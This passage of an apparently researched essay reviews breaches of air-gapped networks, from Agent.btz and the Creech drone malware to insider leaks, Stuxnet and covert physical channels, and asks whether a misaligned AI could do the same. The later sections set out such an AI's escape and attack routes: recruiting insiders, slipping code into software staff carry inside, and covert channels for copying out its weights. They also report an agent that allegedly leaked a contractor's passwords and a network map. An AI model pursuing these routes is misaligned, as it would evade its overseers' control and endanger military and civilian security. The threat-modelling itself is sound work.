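NSA analysts found the worm on both SIPRNet, the Secret network, and JWICS, the Top Secret one, according to Chesney's *Uncertain Rules of Engagement in Cyberspace* (2011), which summarizes reporting by Ellen Nakashima of the Washington Post. Four former NSA directors recalled the episode at a security conference in March 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026) reports that a five-person team was investigating suspicious activity on a Defense Department network in October 2008 when it found 1,500 pieces of Russian malware. The figure could refer to 1,500 different programs or to 1,500 copies of very few. Nakasone has described the networks involved as the ones Central Command was using to fight its wars.

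The military's first major step was to ban thumb drives and similar devices in November 2008. The order came from the commander of US Strategic Command, which was then responsible for defending military networks, and it covered memory sticks, thumb drives and camera memory cards, according to F. E. Warren Air Force Base's *Flash media possible cause of Predator Drone Virus* (2011). The ban lasted until February 2010. It was blunt but sensible, because the worm spread mainly through removable drives.

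The military spent nearly 14 months, on and off, removing the worm from infected machines, in an effort it named Operation Buckshot Yankee. In 2007 the security company Symantec had given SillyFDC its lowest risk rating, and the worm's sophistication does not explain the delay. A larger problem was that the defenders did not know what computers they had. General Kevin Chilton, the head of Strategic Command, told a conference that he had asked how many computers were on the network and how they were configured, and "couldn't get an answer in over a month". By Lynn's count the Pentagon had about seven million computers and similar devices on 15,000 networks, spread over bases around the world, and keeping them running was a full-time job for more than 90,000 people. With so many machines, one forgotten drive could reinfect a network that technicians had just cleaned.

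In a report carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn in June 2011, Anup Ghosh, a former scientist at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, said the worm's configuration made it likely to remain a threat.

Shachtman's military sources credit the operation with several lasting changes. The Pentagon sped up the installation of software to monitor each computer for threats. It also made security training and software patches mandatory, and learned more about what was connected to its networks. Chilton said senior officers had previously left such matters to system administrators but now treated them as their own responsibility.

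Lynn, the official then shaping the Pentagon's cyber strategy, concluded that the United States could not rely on perimeter defenses. He told the New York audience that routine updates, firewalls and intrusion detectors might deal with about 80 percent of attacks, which he called a very rough estimate. For the rest, the Pentagon was adding systems that scanned traffic where military networks met the open internet, as well as software to hunt for intruders already inside. He accepted that some malicious code would get through, and said that defenders who found it needed to be able to stop it communicating with the outside.

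His article also reports that the Pentagon took 81 months, on average, to bring a new computer system into operation after first funding it. People who value isolation because it gives defenders time assume that defenders will use that time to repair their weaknesses. In 2008 the military took over a month to begin to say how many computers it had, and more than a year to remove a worm with a very low risk rating. These figures are old, and the reforms after 2008 were meant to improve them, but they are a reason not to assume a quick recovery from a more capable intruder.

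### The founding of Cyber Command

Histories of the worm usually end with the creation of US Cyber Command, the military headquarters for operations in computer networks. Before then, one organisation under Strategic Command defended the Pentagon's networks, led by the director of DISA, and another planned attacks on foreign networks, led by the director of the NSA. In June 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered Strategic Command to replace them with a single command, which began work on 21 May 2010 under General Keith Alexander, who also ran the NSA.

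Agent.btz's role in this reorganisation is less clear than popular accounts suggest. Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar who studies cyber conflict, told C4ISRNET that Buckshot Yankee was the last straw. Shachtman writes that Pentagon leaders were already considering a merger before November 2008 and that the worm greatly accelerated it. According to Warner, the command's historian, modest successes by the two existing organisations also helped persuade Gates in 2008 that one commander should lead both. *CYBER 101* (2022), a short official history by U.S. Cyber Command, covers the merger without mentioning the worm. The worm probably hastened a reorganisation that was already likely.

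### Who sent it, and whether anything got out

Lynn wrote that a foreign intelligence agency, which he never named, had put the code on the drive. Suspicion fell on Russia almost immediately. According to NDTV's *How spy used flash drive to infect US military computers*, the Los Angeles Times reported in 2008 that the matter was serious enough for aides to brief President George W. Bush, and mentioned a possible Russian role. Dawn's 2011 report called Russia the top suspect, citing anonymous sources who gave no reasons.

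Some of the people who had fought the worm were unconvinced. "The code was used by Russian hackers before. But who knows?" one officer told Shachtman. The officer added that months of forensic work had produced no clear result. Shachtman asked why an intelligence service would launch such a feeble attack. Outside specialists had doubts too, and SecurityWeek reported that critics found Lynn's account hard to believe.

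When Shachtman put the objection to him, Lynn repeated that the worm "was tied to a foreign intelligence service" and refused to discuss the forensic evidence. He agreed that it was not a very capable threat. According to Route Fifty's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010), he told reporters on a conference call, "that's the point," because if something so simple could compromise the Pentagon, the Pentagon needed a different strategy. This is a good argument for reform, but it is not evidence of who was responsible.

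The two sides may disagree less than it appears. An intelligence service could have written or adapted a crude worm, released it in a region full of American bases and waited to see where it turned up. That would fit both Lynn's attribution and the officers' view that nobody had aimed the worm at a particular network. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Agent.btz was probably a forerunner of Red October, a later espionage campaign, which gives some support to a link with spies. But shared code or methods are weak evidence of a shared author, because programmers copy one another's work. The official attribution is plausible, though outsiders cannot check it, and Lynn presumably saw evidence that the public has not.

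It is even less certain whether the worm delivered any secrets. Lynn wrote that the infection gave its makers a foothold from which data "could be transferred to servers under foreign control", and that the program was "poised to deliver operational plans". He did not write that it had delivered any. Elsewhere in the article he said that adversaries had acquired thousands of files, including weapons blueprints and operational plans, but he was describing intrusions into American, allied and industry networks in general. An officer who took part in the clean-up told Shachtman that it was unclear how much information the worm had collected, whether any of it got out, and who received it.

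The isolation of the classified networks is a reason to think that the losses were small. The worm could open a backdoor, a hidden way for its makers to reach an infected machine, and send data through it to a distant server. This would normally fail on SIPRNet and JWICS because they have so few connections to the internet. Shachtman quotes another writer's point that without those connections the intruders could not have used the backdoor, or even have known that their worm had reached Central Command.

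This argument overlooks the possibility that USB drives carried information out. Y-Security's *S0092 Agent.btz* (2017) reproduces an entry from the catalogue of malicious software that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. According to the entry, the worm saved information about each computer it infected and created a file on USB drives, which MITRE lists as a way of getting data out. A drive that brought the worm in might therefore have carried information back out if someone later used it on a computer with an internet connection. This would have been slow and very unreliable, since it depended on where staff took their drives next.

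Such a route might be good enough for a patient spy, but it would be close to useless for directing the worm from outside. Its makers would have had to send new instructions in on another drive and wait, perhaps for weeks, to learn what had happened. Isolation therefore probably made Agent.btz much harder to control, even though it did not keep the worm out. An AI outside the boundary would face the same difficulty with any code it managed to get in.

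### Malware at the drone base

Three years after Agent.btz, malware reached computers much closer to weapons. Crews at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada were flying armed Predator and Reaper drones over Afghanistan and other war zones by remote control. On 7 October 2011, Shachtman reported in Wired's Danger Room blog that a keylogger, a program that records everything a user types, had infected computers the pilots used. eWeek's *U.S. Strategic Drone Fleet Infected by Stealthy Keylogger Malware* (2011) summarised his report the next day and noted that the pilots had kept flying their missions.

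The Air Force replied with a press release, Air Force Space Command's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011). It said that the 24th Air Force, the service's network-defence unit, had detected the malware on 15 September, on portable hard drives approved for moving information between systems. The infected machines belonged to a stand-alone mission support network running Windows, part of the ground control system for drone operations. Pilots flew the aircraft through a separate flight control system, and the Air Force said that control of the drones "was never in question".

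The military could blame the 2008 infection on careless use of thumb drives, but the suspected carriers at Creech were drives that the Air Force had approved for transferring data to the network. An isolated network still needs maps, software and mission data from outside, and the malware at Creech seems to have arrived by the same authorised route.

The Air Force also denied that the program was a keylogger. It described the malware as a credential stealer, which collects usernames and passwords, and said such programs are routinely found on ordinary networks. It said the malware was not designed to transmit data or video, or to corrupt files. According to Dark Reading, an Air Force official told the Associated Press that such programs usually targeted the passwords of people who used gambling and gaming sites. If so, the program most likely came from a criminal who did not know it would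 end up at a drone base.

The two descriptions overlap, since some credential stealers record what people type. Two weeks after the official denial, the communications squadron at F. E. Warren Air Force Base told its readers that a virus had infected the drones' cockpits and was logging every keystroke. But the squadron linked to Shachtman's original article, so it was probably repeating his account rather than independently confirming it.

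Shachtman and the Air Force also disagreed about who had raised the alarm. According to the Air Force's press release, the 24th Air Force found the malware and notified the base. Shachtman (2011), in *Get Hacked, Don't Tell*, reported that officials at Creech had known for two weeks and tried to fix the problem themselves, and that the 24th Air Force learned about it from his article. If his account is right, the problem was mostly poor communication, because officials at the base had noticed the infection but had not told the specialists responsible for dealing with it.

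It was also unclear how the clean-up ended. The Air Force said it had isolated the malware, but Nextgov's *Air Force disputes drone virus reports* (2011) noted that the Air Force did not say in its announcement whether the malware had been removed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Predator to Prey?*, drawing on Shachtman's first report, said it was proving difficult to remove.

No one disputed that the drones kept flying. Shachtman himself reported no sign that the malware had damaged any drone system or sent sensitive information outside the military, though three insiders warned him that a full investigation was just beginning.

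The Air Force had an obvious interest in playing the incident down. It said the infected support network was separate from the flight controls but did not explain how. If a password-stealing program could reach a drone base's support computers by accident, a program written to reach them presumably could have done so too. Whether it could then have reached the flight controls depends on how the two systems were separated.

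### Leaks by authorised users

People unknowingly carried Agent.btz and the Creech malware across the boundary, but two large leaks were deliberate.

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables from SIPRNet and gave them to WikiLeaks in 2010. She used discs, and began while the ban on USB drives was still in force. A blog post from before her trial, emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks*, notes that investigators suspected her of taking entire databases on removable media, which the military had supposedly cracked down on after Agent.btz. A court-martial convicted her in 2013.

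Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer systems for the Massachusetts Air National Guard and had access to JWICS, leaked Top Secret material without using a drive. He shared it with friends in an online chat group, at first by typing out what he had read and later by photographing printed documents he had taken home. The leak became public in April 2023, and he pleaded guilty the following year.

A stricter rule or a disabled disc drive could have stopped Manning's use of discs, but controls on the network's connections were largely irrelevant to Teixeira's methods. A system with hundreds of thousands of authorised users will probably always include a few who are willing to leak.

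A misaligned AI could use such an insider to carry data out of a classified network, and perhaps to bring data in, since someone who can copy files onto a disc may also be able to load files from one. But the leaks by Manning and Teixeira are only partial evidence that an AI could arrange this. Both acted for their own reasons, and as far as the public record shows, no outside party recruited either of them. An AI would have to find the right person and win them over without being reported.

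### From infection to control of a weapon

These incidents are strong evidence that code can get into an isolated network. Agent.btz was an ordinary program, and the Creech malware may not have been meant for the military at all. Both reached military systems behind a network boundary without having to defeat encryption, apparently on storage devices that people were using for work. An AI able to write competent malware would not need superhuman ability to do the same, though it would face better defences than those of 2008.

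These breaches are far weaker evidence about whether an intruder could use a network to fight. No intruder in these cases fired a weapon, flew a drone or issued an order. There is no public sign that anyone outside steered the code after it arrived, and Agent.btz spread wherever people carried the infected drives. To take control of a weapon, an intruder would have to reach particular machines, understand specialised software and get past whatever separated those machines from the rest of the network. The makers of Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, had to solve problems of this kind. Agent.btz was built only to copy itself and collect information, so we can infer little from it about how hard taking control of a weapon would have been.

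The public record is also a poor guide to how often isolation fails, because it contains only the breaches that somebody detected and that officials or journalists then disclosed. The Pentagon confirmed Agent.btz nearly two years after the first press reports, and the Air Force declassified details of the Creech infection only after a reporter had written about it. Other infections may have stayed secret or gone unnoticed. Officials do not publish a count of the infected drives and would-be leakers that the defences stopped.

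## Stuxnet and other attacks that crossed air gaps

Unlike Agent.btz, the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, was built only to wear out the centrifuges at one Iranian uranium plant, whose control systems had no internet connection. Most researchers believe the United States and Israel built it, though neither government has formally admitted this. Stuxnet is the best evidence that code can cross an air gap and damage machinery on the other side without further help from its makers, but they needed a great deal of help beforehand.

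### The plant and its weak point

The Fuel Enrichment Plant at Natanz enriches uranium, which can fuel a reactor or, after much more enrichment, a bomb. Each centrifuge spins uranium gas in a tall rotor about 1,000 times a second to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so Iran piped them together in groups of 164, called cascades.

In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control, gives the fullest public account of the control systems at Natanz and what Stuxnet did to them. He explains that Iran was using an obsolete European centrifuge design, which the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen, and never got it to run reliably. Iran coped by making centrifuges faster than they broke. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the pipes until engineers could replace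 it, and the rest of the cascade kept running. Staff were used to broken centrifuges, so a saboteur who broke a few more might escape notice for a long time.

Industrial controllers, which are small computers with no screen or keyboard, ran the valves and motors at Natanz. Engineers program them from a Windows computer, often a laptop, and can then unplug it. The controllers could not be reached from the internet, but people carry laptops and USB drives from one network to another.

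### How the worm got in

Researchers at the security company Symantec later found an older version of the worm. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that this version was in development by November 2005 and in circulation by November 2007. It spread only through project files for the software that engineers use to program Siemens controllers. Langner concludes that someone had to install it on a computer at the plant or pass on an infected file.

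A newer version that appeared in June 2009 could copy itself across local networks and onto USB drives. Langner takes this as a sign that the attackers could no longer infect the computers of authorised staff directly, or had never been able to reach the people who ran the part of the plant that was now the target.

Each copy of the newer worm kept a record of the computers it had passed through. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* uses the records from 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. These ten occurred between June 2009 and May 2010. At one organisation, the same infected drive was plugged into three computers. At another, the first infection came 12 hours after the attackers finished building the worm. If the computers' clocks were right, the attackers could reach someone there very quickly.

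Symantec does not name the five organisations. Langner argues that the attackers chose contractors, whose security was weaker than the plant's and whose staff would eventually take a laptop or drive inside and plug it in. He thinks insiders who unwittingly carry malware matter much more than the few who mean harm.

Contractors also spread the worm beyond its target. It moved only between computers that shared a network or exchanged USB drives, which is why Langner rejects the popular story that a programming mistake let it escape. But contractors have other clients, and some of those clients' private networks stretch across continents through encrypted internet links. By the end of September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran.

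According to later reporting, the operation had a human agent inside the plant. Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran*, cited intelligence sources who said that the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, for help in 2004. The AIVD had already recruited an Iranian engineer, who posed as a mechanic for a front company, got into Natanz, supplied data that the worm's developers needed, and later helped deliver the worm.

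In January 2024, Modderkolk gave a different account of the agent in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* reports that the newspaper identified him as Erik van Sabben, a Dutchman who worked in Dubai for a company serving Iran's oil and gas industry. According to NL Times, the AIVD recruited him in 2005, and the worm was probably in a water pump he installed at Natanz. De Volkskrant could not establish whether he knew what he was doing. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* describes the argument that followed in the Netherlands over how much the Dutch services knew and whether they had properly informed ministers and parliament.

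The claim that a pump delivered Stuxnet is hard to reconcile with the technical evidence. The 2007 version travelled in project files, so a pump could have delivered it only if a suitable file or computer came with it. The two newspapers also report different nationalities for the agent. Both report that the attackers had somebody inside Natanz, which is plausible because the 2007 version could not have got there by itself. If van Sabben did not know what he was carrying, the attackers did not need a willing traitor to deliver it.

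### How it found and damaged the centrifuges

The newer worm searched for Siemens controllers and compared the equipment attached to them with a description in its code. The controller had to be a particular model and be running at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set a motor's speed, from either of two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland. The worm then monitored the motors for nearly 13 days to check that they were running at the expected speeds. Because of these checks, it could infect computers in more than 155 countries without affecting almost any of the machinery connected to them.

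When everything matched, the worm ordered the motors to speed up from their normal rate of about 1,064 turns a second towards 1,410 for 15 minutes. About 27 days later it ordered them to slow almost to a stop, over 50 minutes, and then return to normal speed. The two attacks alternated from then on.

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, calculate in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that 1,410 turns a second is close to the speed at which the aluminium rotor would fly apart. They doubt that the motors reached either the highest or the lowest speed the worm set. At the rate of acceleration it set, the rotor would have been turning between 1,324 and 1,381 times a second when the 15 minutes ran out, and the slowdown may have lowered the speed by less than 200. But a rotor also has critical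 speeds at which it vibrates, and it can break each time it passes through one.

The 2007 version instead closed valves so that gas kept entering a cascade but could not leave, and it falsified the pressure measurements that would have opened the relief valves. The rising pressure strained the rotors. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) notes that this attack affected six of the 18 cascades in a module, which could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operator suspicious. Langner also thinks the attackers were holding back, because the code monitored the centrifuges closely and stopped before the damage became spectacular. He infers that the aim was to shorten the centrifuges' lives and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence.

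Operators saw normal readings during both kinds of attack. Before closing the valves, the 2007 version recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, which it then played in a loop to the control room and the automatic alarms. The cruder speed attack suspended the controller's usual program, so the speeds in the controller's memory stopped updating, and any screen that displayed them would have shown the last normal values. Many accounts confuse the two methods. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), a University of Amsterdam thesis, still describes operators looking at recordings from weeks earlier while the worm changed the speeds.

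Stuxnet falsified only the instrument readings. Langner points out that workers in the hall could have heard the rotors slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. People who rely on military displays would have a similar defence only if they had a second source of information that the intruder had not reached.

A small Belarusian company, VirusBlokAda, reported Stuxnet in June 2010, and by August Symantec had worked out that it altered industrial controllers. The newer version's aggressive spreading had led to its discovery. An unidentified person had submitted the older, valve-closing version to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was at the time.

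### How many centrifuges broke

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Albright and colleagues derived it from the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit the plant. Iran had 8,692 centrifuges installed there in November 2009. By late January 2010 it had disconnected 11 cascades in one module, and around that time it removed and replaced about 1,000 machines, which Albright and colleagues inferred had broken.

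Inspectors can count centrifuges without knowing why any of them failed. Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that up to 10 percent might fail in an ordinary year, or about 870 at a plant the size of Natanz. So the number of failures was less remarkable than the short period in which they happened. Albright and colleagues considered other explanations, including a badly made batch of machines, but thought a bad batch would not explain why the module had run for months before failing. They could not confirm that Natanz used the frequency converters the worm targeted.

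Iranian officials gave lower figures or none. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said enemies had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges" with software installed in electronic parts. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said his staff had caught the virus before it did any harm. Both men had reasons to minimise the damage. Ahmadinejad's wording could also describe components tampered with before delivery, an older form of sabotage against the same programme.

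The attack looks much weaker when judged by its effect on uranium production. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports that Albright's group, two months after its first estimate, concluded that the worm had helped to slow the programme but had not stopped Iran from stockpiling enriched uranium. Production rose between November 2009 and February 2010. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of the worm's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and suggests that the worm may have done Iran more good than harm. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, and quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's view that Stuxnet caused at best a temporary slowdown.

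These judgements are mostly compatible. Iran kept at least half as many spare centrifuges as it was running, so it could lose 1,000 and still increase production. Langner puts the delay to the programme at about two years, but warns that no outsider knows how many controllers the worm infected, and that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had another cause. The estimate of centrifuges lost also excludes any that the valve attack broke before 2009.

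Later writers have treated the figure of 1,000 centrifuges as more certain than its source did. Albright and colleagues called their paper a preliminary assessment and put a question mark in its title, but Aanonsen cites it for the destruction of "over a thousand centrifuges". Stuxnet probably broke centrifuges at Natanz, and the number could well be in the hundreds. The exact number matters little for judging whether isolation worked, because either 300 or 1,000 broken centrifuges would mean that the code had reached the controllers and worked.

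### What the attackers needed

The worm carried all its instructions for sabotage. Symantec reasons that the attackers designed it this way because the target computers were unlikely to have internet access. Where an infected computer did have access, the worm reported to servers abroad and could fetch updates, and copies on the same local network could pass newer versions to one another. The attack on the centrifuges did not depend on this reporting or updating. In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked connections to the servers, and Langner writes that the worm then operated entirely by itself, as its makers had intended.

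Stuxnet therefore needed no return path, so an inward-pointing data diode would not have stopped the sabotage once an infected file had crossed.

The lack of a return path also had drawbacks. The attackers could not call off the attack, because the worm had no function for removing its code from an infected controller, even if the computer beside it could still reach the servers. They also could not correct mistakes on the controllers. Code that cannot receive new instructions has to carry an accurate description of its target, and that description can go out of date. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, and Langner says this would have made the valve attack useless.

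At least four and a half years passed between the start of Stuxnet's development and its discovery. Symantec speculates that the newer version alone took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. The code also posed as legitimate software using digital certificates stolen from two technology companies. Because the companies' premises were close together, Symantec thinks someone may have physically entered both to steal the certificates.

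The attackers also had unusually good intelligence. They apparently knew which frequency converters Natanz used, which even the IAEA's inspectors did not know. They also knew how the pressure sensors worked with the relief valves.

Stuxnet's makers then had to test the worm. Langner argues that a program this complicated could not have worked reliably without rehearsal, and that the rehearsal must have used a complete working cascade filled with real uranium gas, because an empty centrifuge reacts differently to changes in speed and pressure. He says criminals and terrorists could not build a copy of a secret enrichment plant. This supports Winter-Levy's point about rehearsal. Stuxnet's makers overcame the difficulty, but with equipment that very few governments have.

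Langner leaves open the possibility of groups other than governments mounting such attacks. He distinguishes Stuxnet's methods, which anyone could now study, from the demands of attacking one secret plant. Power stations and chemical works use standard controllers from a handful of suppliers, so attackers willing to accept cruder and less reliable results could use what they learned about one plant to attack many others. He also thinks that defenders who responded to Stuxnet by recommending air gaps, antivirus software and security patches had misunderstood it.

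Military systems fall between these cases. A missile launch system resembles Natanz because few copies exist, the design is secret and outsiders can't buy one to practise on. The networks around it are more ordinary, with commercial routers and Windows computers that an attacker can study. Stuxnet suggests that getting through these networks would be much easier than the last step to the weapon, which would require most of the intelligence and testing. This leaves open whether an AI could supply what the Stuxnet attackers got from spies and laboratories.

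### Other malware built for isolated networks

Stuxnet was unusual in its purpose, since most known malware for air-gapped systems steals information. In 2021, Alexis Dorais-Joncas and Facundo Muñoz of the Slovak security company ESET reviewed every known family of malware for air-gapped systems. They found 17, discovered over about 15 years, and called them frameworks because each consists of several programs that work together. Vumetric's *Researches Detail 17 Malicious Frameworks Used to Attack Air-Gapped Networks* (2021) reports that four of them turned up in the first half of 2020.

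All 17 were for espionage and used USB drives to carry data in and out. SecurityWeek notes that they all targeted Windows. WeLiveSecurity (2021), the company's research blog, attributes all of them to advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced groups that pursue chosen targets for months or years, usually on behalf of a state.

All 17 frameworks could send information out, but this result follows from how the researchers chose their cases. *Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022) defines a framework as malware with a hidden offline channel between the isolated system and the attacker, which excludes any program that carried its orders in and never reported back. The review therefore shows that attackers have repeatedly used USB drives as return paths, but it cannot show how often an attack needs one.

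The two researchers divide the frameworks into "connected" and "offline" ones. In a connected framework, the attackers also control a computer with internet access near the isolated network. An employee who moves a drive between the two unknowingly carries commands in and stolen files out. An offline framework has no such relay, so somebody has to collect the drive. An AI acting from the internet could in principle run a connected framework without dealing with anyone on site, though with the same long waits that Agent.btz's makers would have faced.

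This method still works against governments. The espionage group GoldenJackal used USB drives to steal sensitive information from air-gapped government systems at least three times, according to a 2024 ESET report summarised in TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*. The victims included a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus and a government organisation in the European Union. Nobody has established who the group works for.

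These thefts are useful evidence because they are recent. Agent.btz and Stuxnet date from a time when Windows ran programs from newly inserted drives much more readily, but GoldenJackal was still crossing air gaps more than a decade later, so better software had not closed the route. The thefts are weaker evidence about harder targets, because an embassy's isolated computers may have had few specialists looking after them, while SIPRNet and JWICS have thousands. In a press release about the 2021 review, ESET quotes Dorais-Joncas as saying that an air gap gives extra protection but "is not a silver bullet", since it does nothing about outdated systems or careless staff.

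### Sound, light and radio

Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have spent more than a decade showing that an isolated computer can send out data through its physical side effects. Software can vary the speed of a cooling fan, flash an indicator light, change how hot the processor runs, or use memory in a pattern that produces faint radio waves. A nearby microphone, camera, temperature sensor or radio receiver picks up the changes and turns them back into data.

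Most of these channels are slow and work only over short distances. In the group's experiments, heat carried about eight bits an hour between computers 40 centimetres apart. Fan noise carried up to 900 bits an hour, at distances of up to eight metres. Radio waves from memory chips carried about 1,000 bits a second at up to seven metres. Light can carry data faster and further, but the receiver needs a clear view of the source.

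The fan would take about six minutes to send a 12-character password and about a year to send a one-megabyte document. The radio channel could send the document in a little over two hours, but an AI model whose files filled a terabyte would need roughly 250 years to copy itself out that way. These methods could therefore leak a secret key or a short message, but they are too slow for a large model to escape.

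These channels also don't help an attacker get in. Malware must already be running on the isolated computer before it can send anything, and a receiver must be within range. In a guarded building where staff leave their phones outside, getting a receiver into place may be about as hard as carrying a drive out. Most of the channels only send data out, because the isolated computer would need a sensor, such as a microphone or camera, to receive orders.

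WeLiveSecurity pointed out in 2021 that none of these techniques had been used in a publicly disclosed attack, and no confirmed case seems to have emerged since. Spies might use them undetected, but an attacker who can get malware onto an isolated computer with a USB drive can usually get data out the same way, more easily and in far larger amounts. The laboratory work matters most for sites that already guard against USB drives.

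### What the record leaves out

A list of known breaches makes isolation look weaker than it is, because it leaves out the attempts that failed. As with the American breaches, outsiders don't know how many there were. Suppose 20 attacks on isolated networks had succeeded. The barrier would have stopped half of all attempts if another 20 had failed, but 99 percent if 2,000 had failed.

Successful attacks that were never discovered bias the record in the other direction. The Langner Group judged in *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013) that the valve attack would never have come to light without the later, noisier version of the worm. The attackers had left the old attack code inside the new program, where it no longer ran but investigators could find it. One of the most sophisticated attacks ever published is known only because of that carelessness, and more careful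 attackers may have carried out others that remain undiscovered.

Outsiders cannot calculate how far the two errors cancel out. ESET's 17 frameworks amount to little more than one a year worldwide. That could mean that few groups try to cross air gaps because it is so hard, or that most of the malware that crosses is never found.

The known attacks also depend on where people have looked. Security companies learn about malware mainly from their customers' computers and from files that people submit, and most of those computers run Windows. They would be much less likely to see code hidden in hardware or in an industrial controller that runs no security software. The four discoveries in early 2020 may mean that attacks had increased, or only that researchers had learned what to look for. Aanonsen similarly complains that the history of Stuxnet rests on "opaque and selectively available sources",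 many of them officials who chose what to tell journalists.

A single well-documented success is enough to show that attacks can cross air gaps, and at Natanz the code very probably damaged equipment without further orders. The known cases are a fair guide to what a successful attack can require, but a weaker guide to military networks, because armed forces seldom let outside companies examine malware from their classified systems.

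## Whether AI systems could do what those attackers did

To attack an isolated network, an intruder needs knowledge of the target, a way to carry code across the gap, a flaw or password that gives access to the machines there, the ability to work inside without help, and a way to do damage without having to report back. Stuxnet's makers met these needs with spies, contractors, a test plant and years of preparation. AI systems in late 2026 are very good at breaking into networks they can reach, but there is much less evidence that they could supply everything else.

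Before 2026, the case that AI systems could carry out such attacks was largely theoretical. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that armed forces could build agents that plan and carry out cyber operations entirely by themselves, and that losing control of one could be catastrophic. They use the "cyber kill chain", the defence company Lockheed Martin's seven-stage model of a cyberattack, and cite AI tools that can handle the first six stages with little or no help. In the seventh, the attacker carries out the purpose of the attack, such as stealing data or wiping records. They thought most of the remaining work was joining the tools together. But their worked example is an attack on an electoral commission with internet-facing systems, and they do not directly discuss air gaps, so their argument needs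 checking against an isolated target.

### Knowledge of the target

Much of the preparation for an attack is reading, which suits language models. Dubber and Lazar describe programs that collect, translate and summarise public information and use it to sketch a target's network, work that used to take analysts days. They also report that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have confirmed the use of models by Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean units to process stolen mailboxes and outline networks.

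A model may also work out things that no single document states. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports an example from Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom. An AI given a military organisation's maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment reports and deployment information could name the units most likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days, which amounts to a list of weak points. Lee's example is hypothetical, and he works for a company that sells security products. But intelligence analysts have long pieced secrets together in this way, and a model can process far more material than they can.

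Inference has limits, however. Stuxnet's makers could not have learned the details of Natanz's equipment by reading unless somebody had written them down somewhere accessible. An AI that needed the design of a launch control system would likewise have to steal documents or find an engineer willing to talk. It would also lack a working copy to practise on. No published test seems to have measured whether a model can successfully attack unfamiliar military equipment without such a copy.

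### A carrier

An AI on an outside server cannot plug in a USB drive, so it needs a person or a routine delivery to carry its code across the air gap. Dubber and Lazar cite research in which language models wrote deceptive e-mails that could get past modern spam filters. Such an e-mail may be enough against a connected network, where one careless click can let an attacker in. To reach SIPRNet this way, the AI would have to persuade someone to bring a file into a controlled building and load it onto a classified computer. No AI is publicly known to have done this.

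But an AI might not have to recruit anyone if its code were in software the military wanted. In October 2026 WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that a contractor from the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a Pentagon system on NIPRNet. Several intelligence agencies use the system. According to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says*, the agent ran on the system for two months with administrative access and added code to it on the contractor's behalf. The agent also appears to have sent the contractor's passwords and a map of NIPRNet to an outside website.

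Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit, and the Pentagon would not comment. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* notes that Accenture did not name the investigators or clarify whether it was denying that the connection happened. The story therefore rests on WIRED's sources, who also claimed that Accenture employees did not treat the connection as urgent once they knew about it, according to TechRadar's *'It's 100 percent a national security threat'*.

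NIPRNet has gateways to the internet, so the agent did not cross an air gap, and WIRED found no sign that hackers had got into a classified system. The case matters because developers often test tools on NIPRNet before moving them to SIPRNet and JWICS. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, told WIRED that code could behave normally on NIPRNet and then do something malicious on SIPRNet. Nobody has accused this agent of writing such code. But if a misaligned AI did write it, the military's own staff would carry it across the boundary, with no reason to think they were breaking a rule. The main protection would be code review, which gets harder as agents write more of the code.

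The map could also have helped with the first need. Matt Triner, who runs a Washington technology consultancy, said that a network map helps an attacker identify important systems and see how they connect. A map of NIPRNet might show where to find people and suppliers who also work on SIPRNet, though it would not show the inside of SIPRNet.

### A way in

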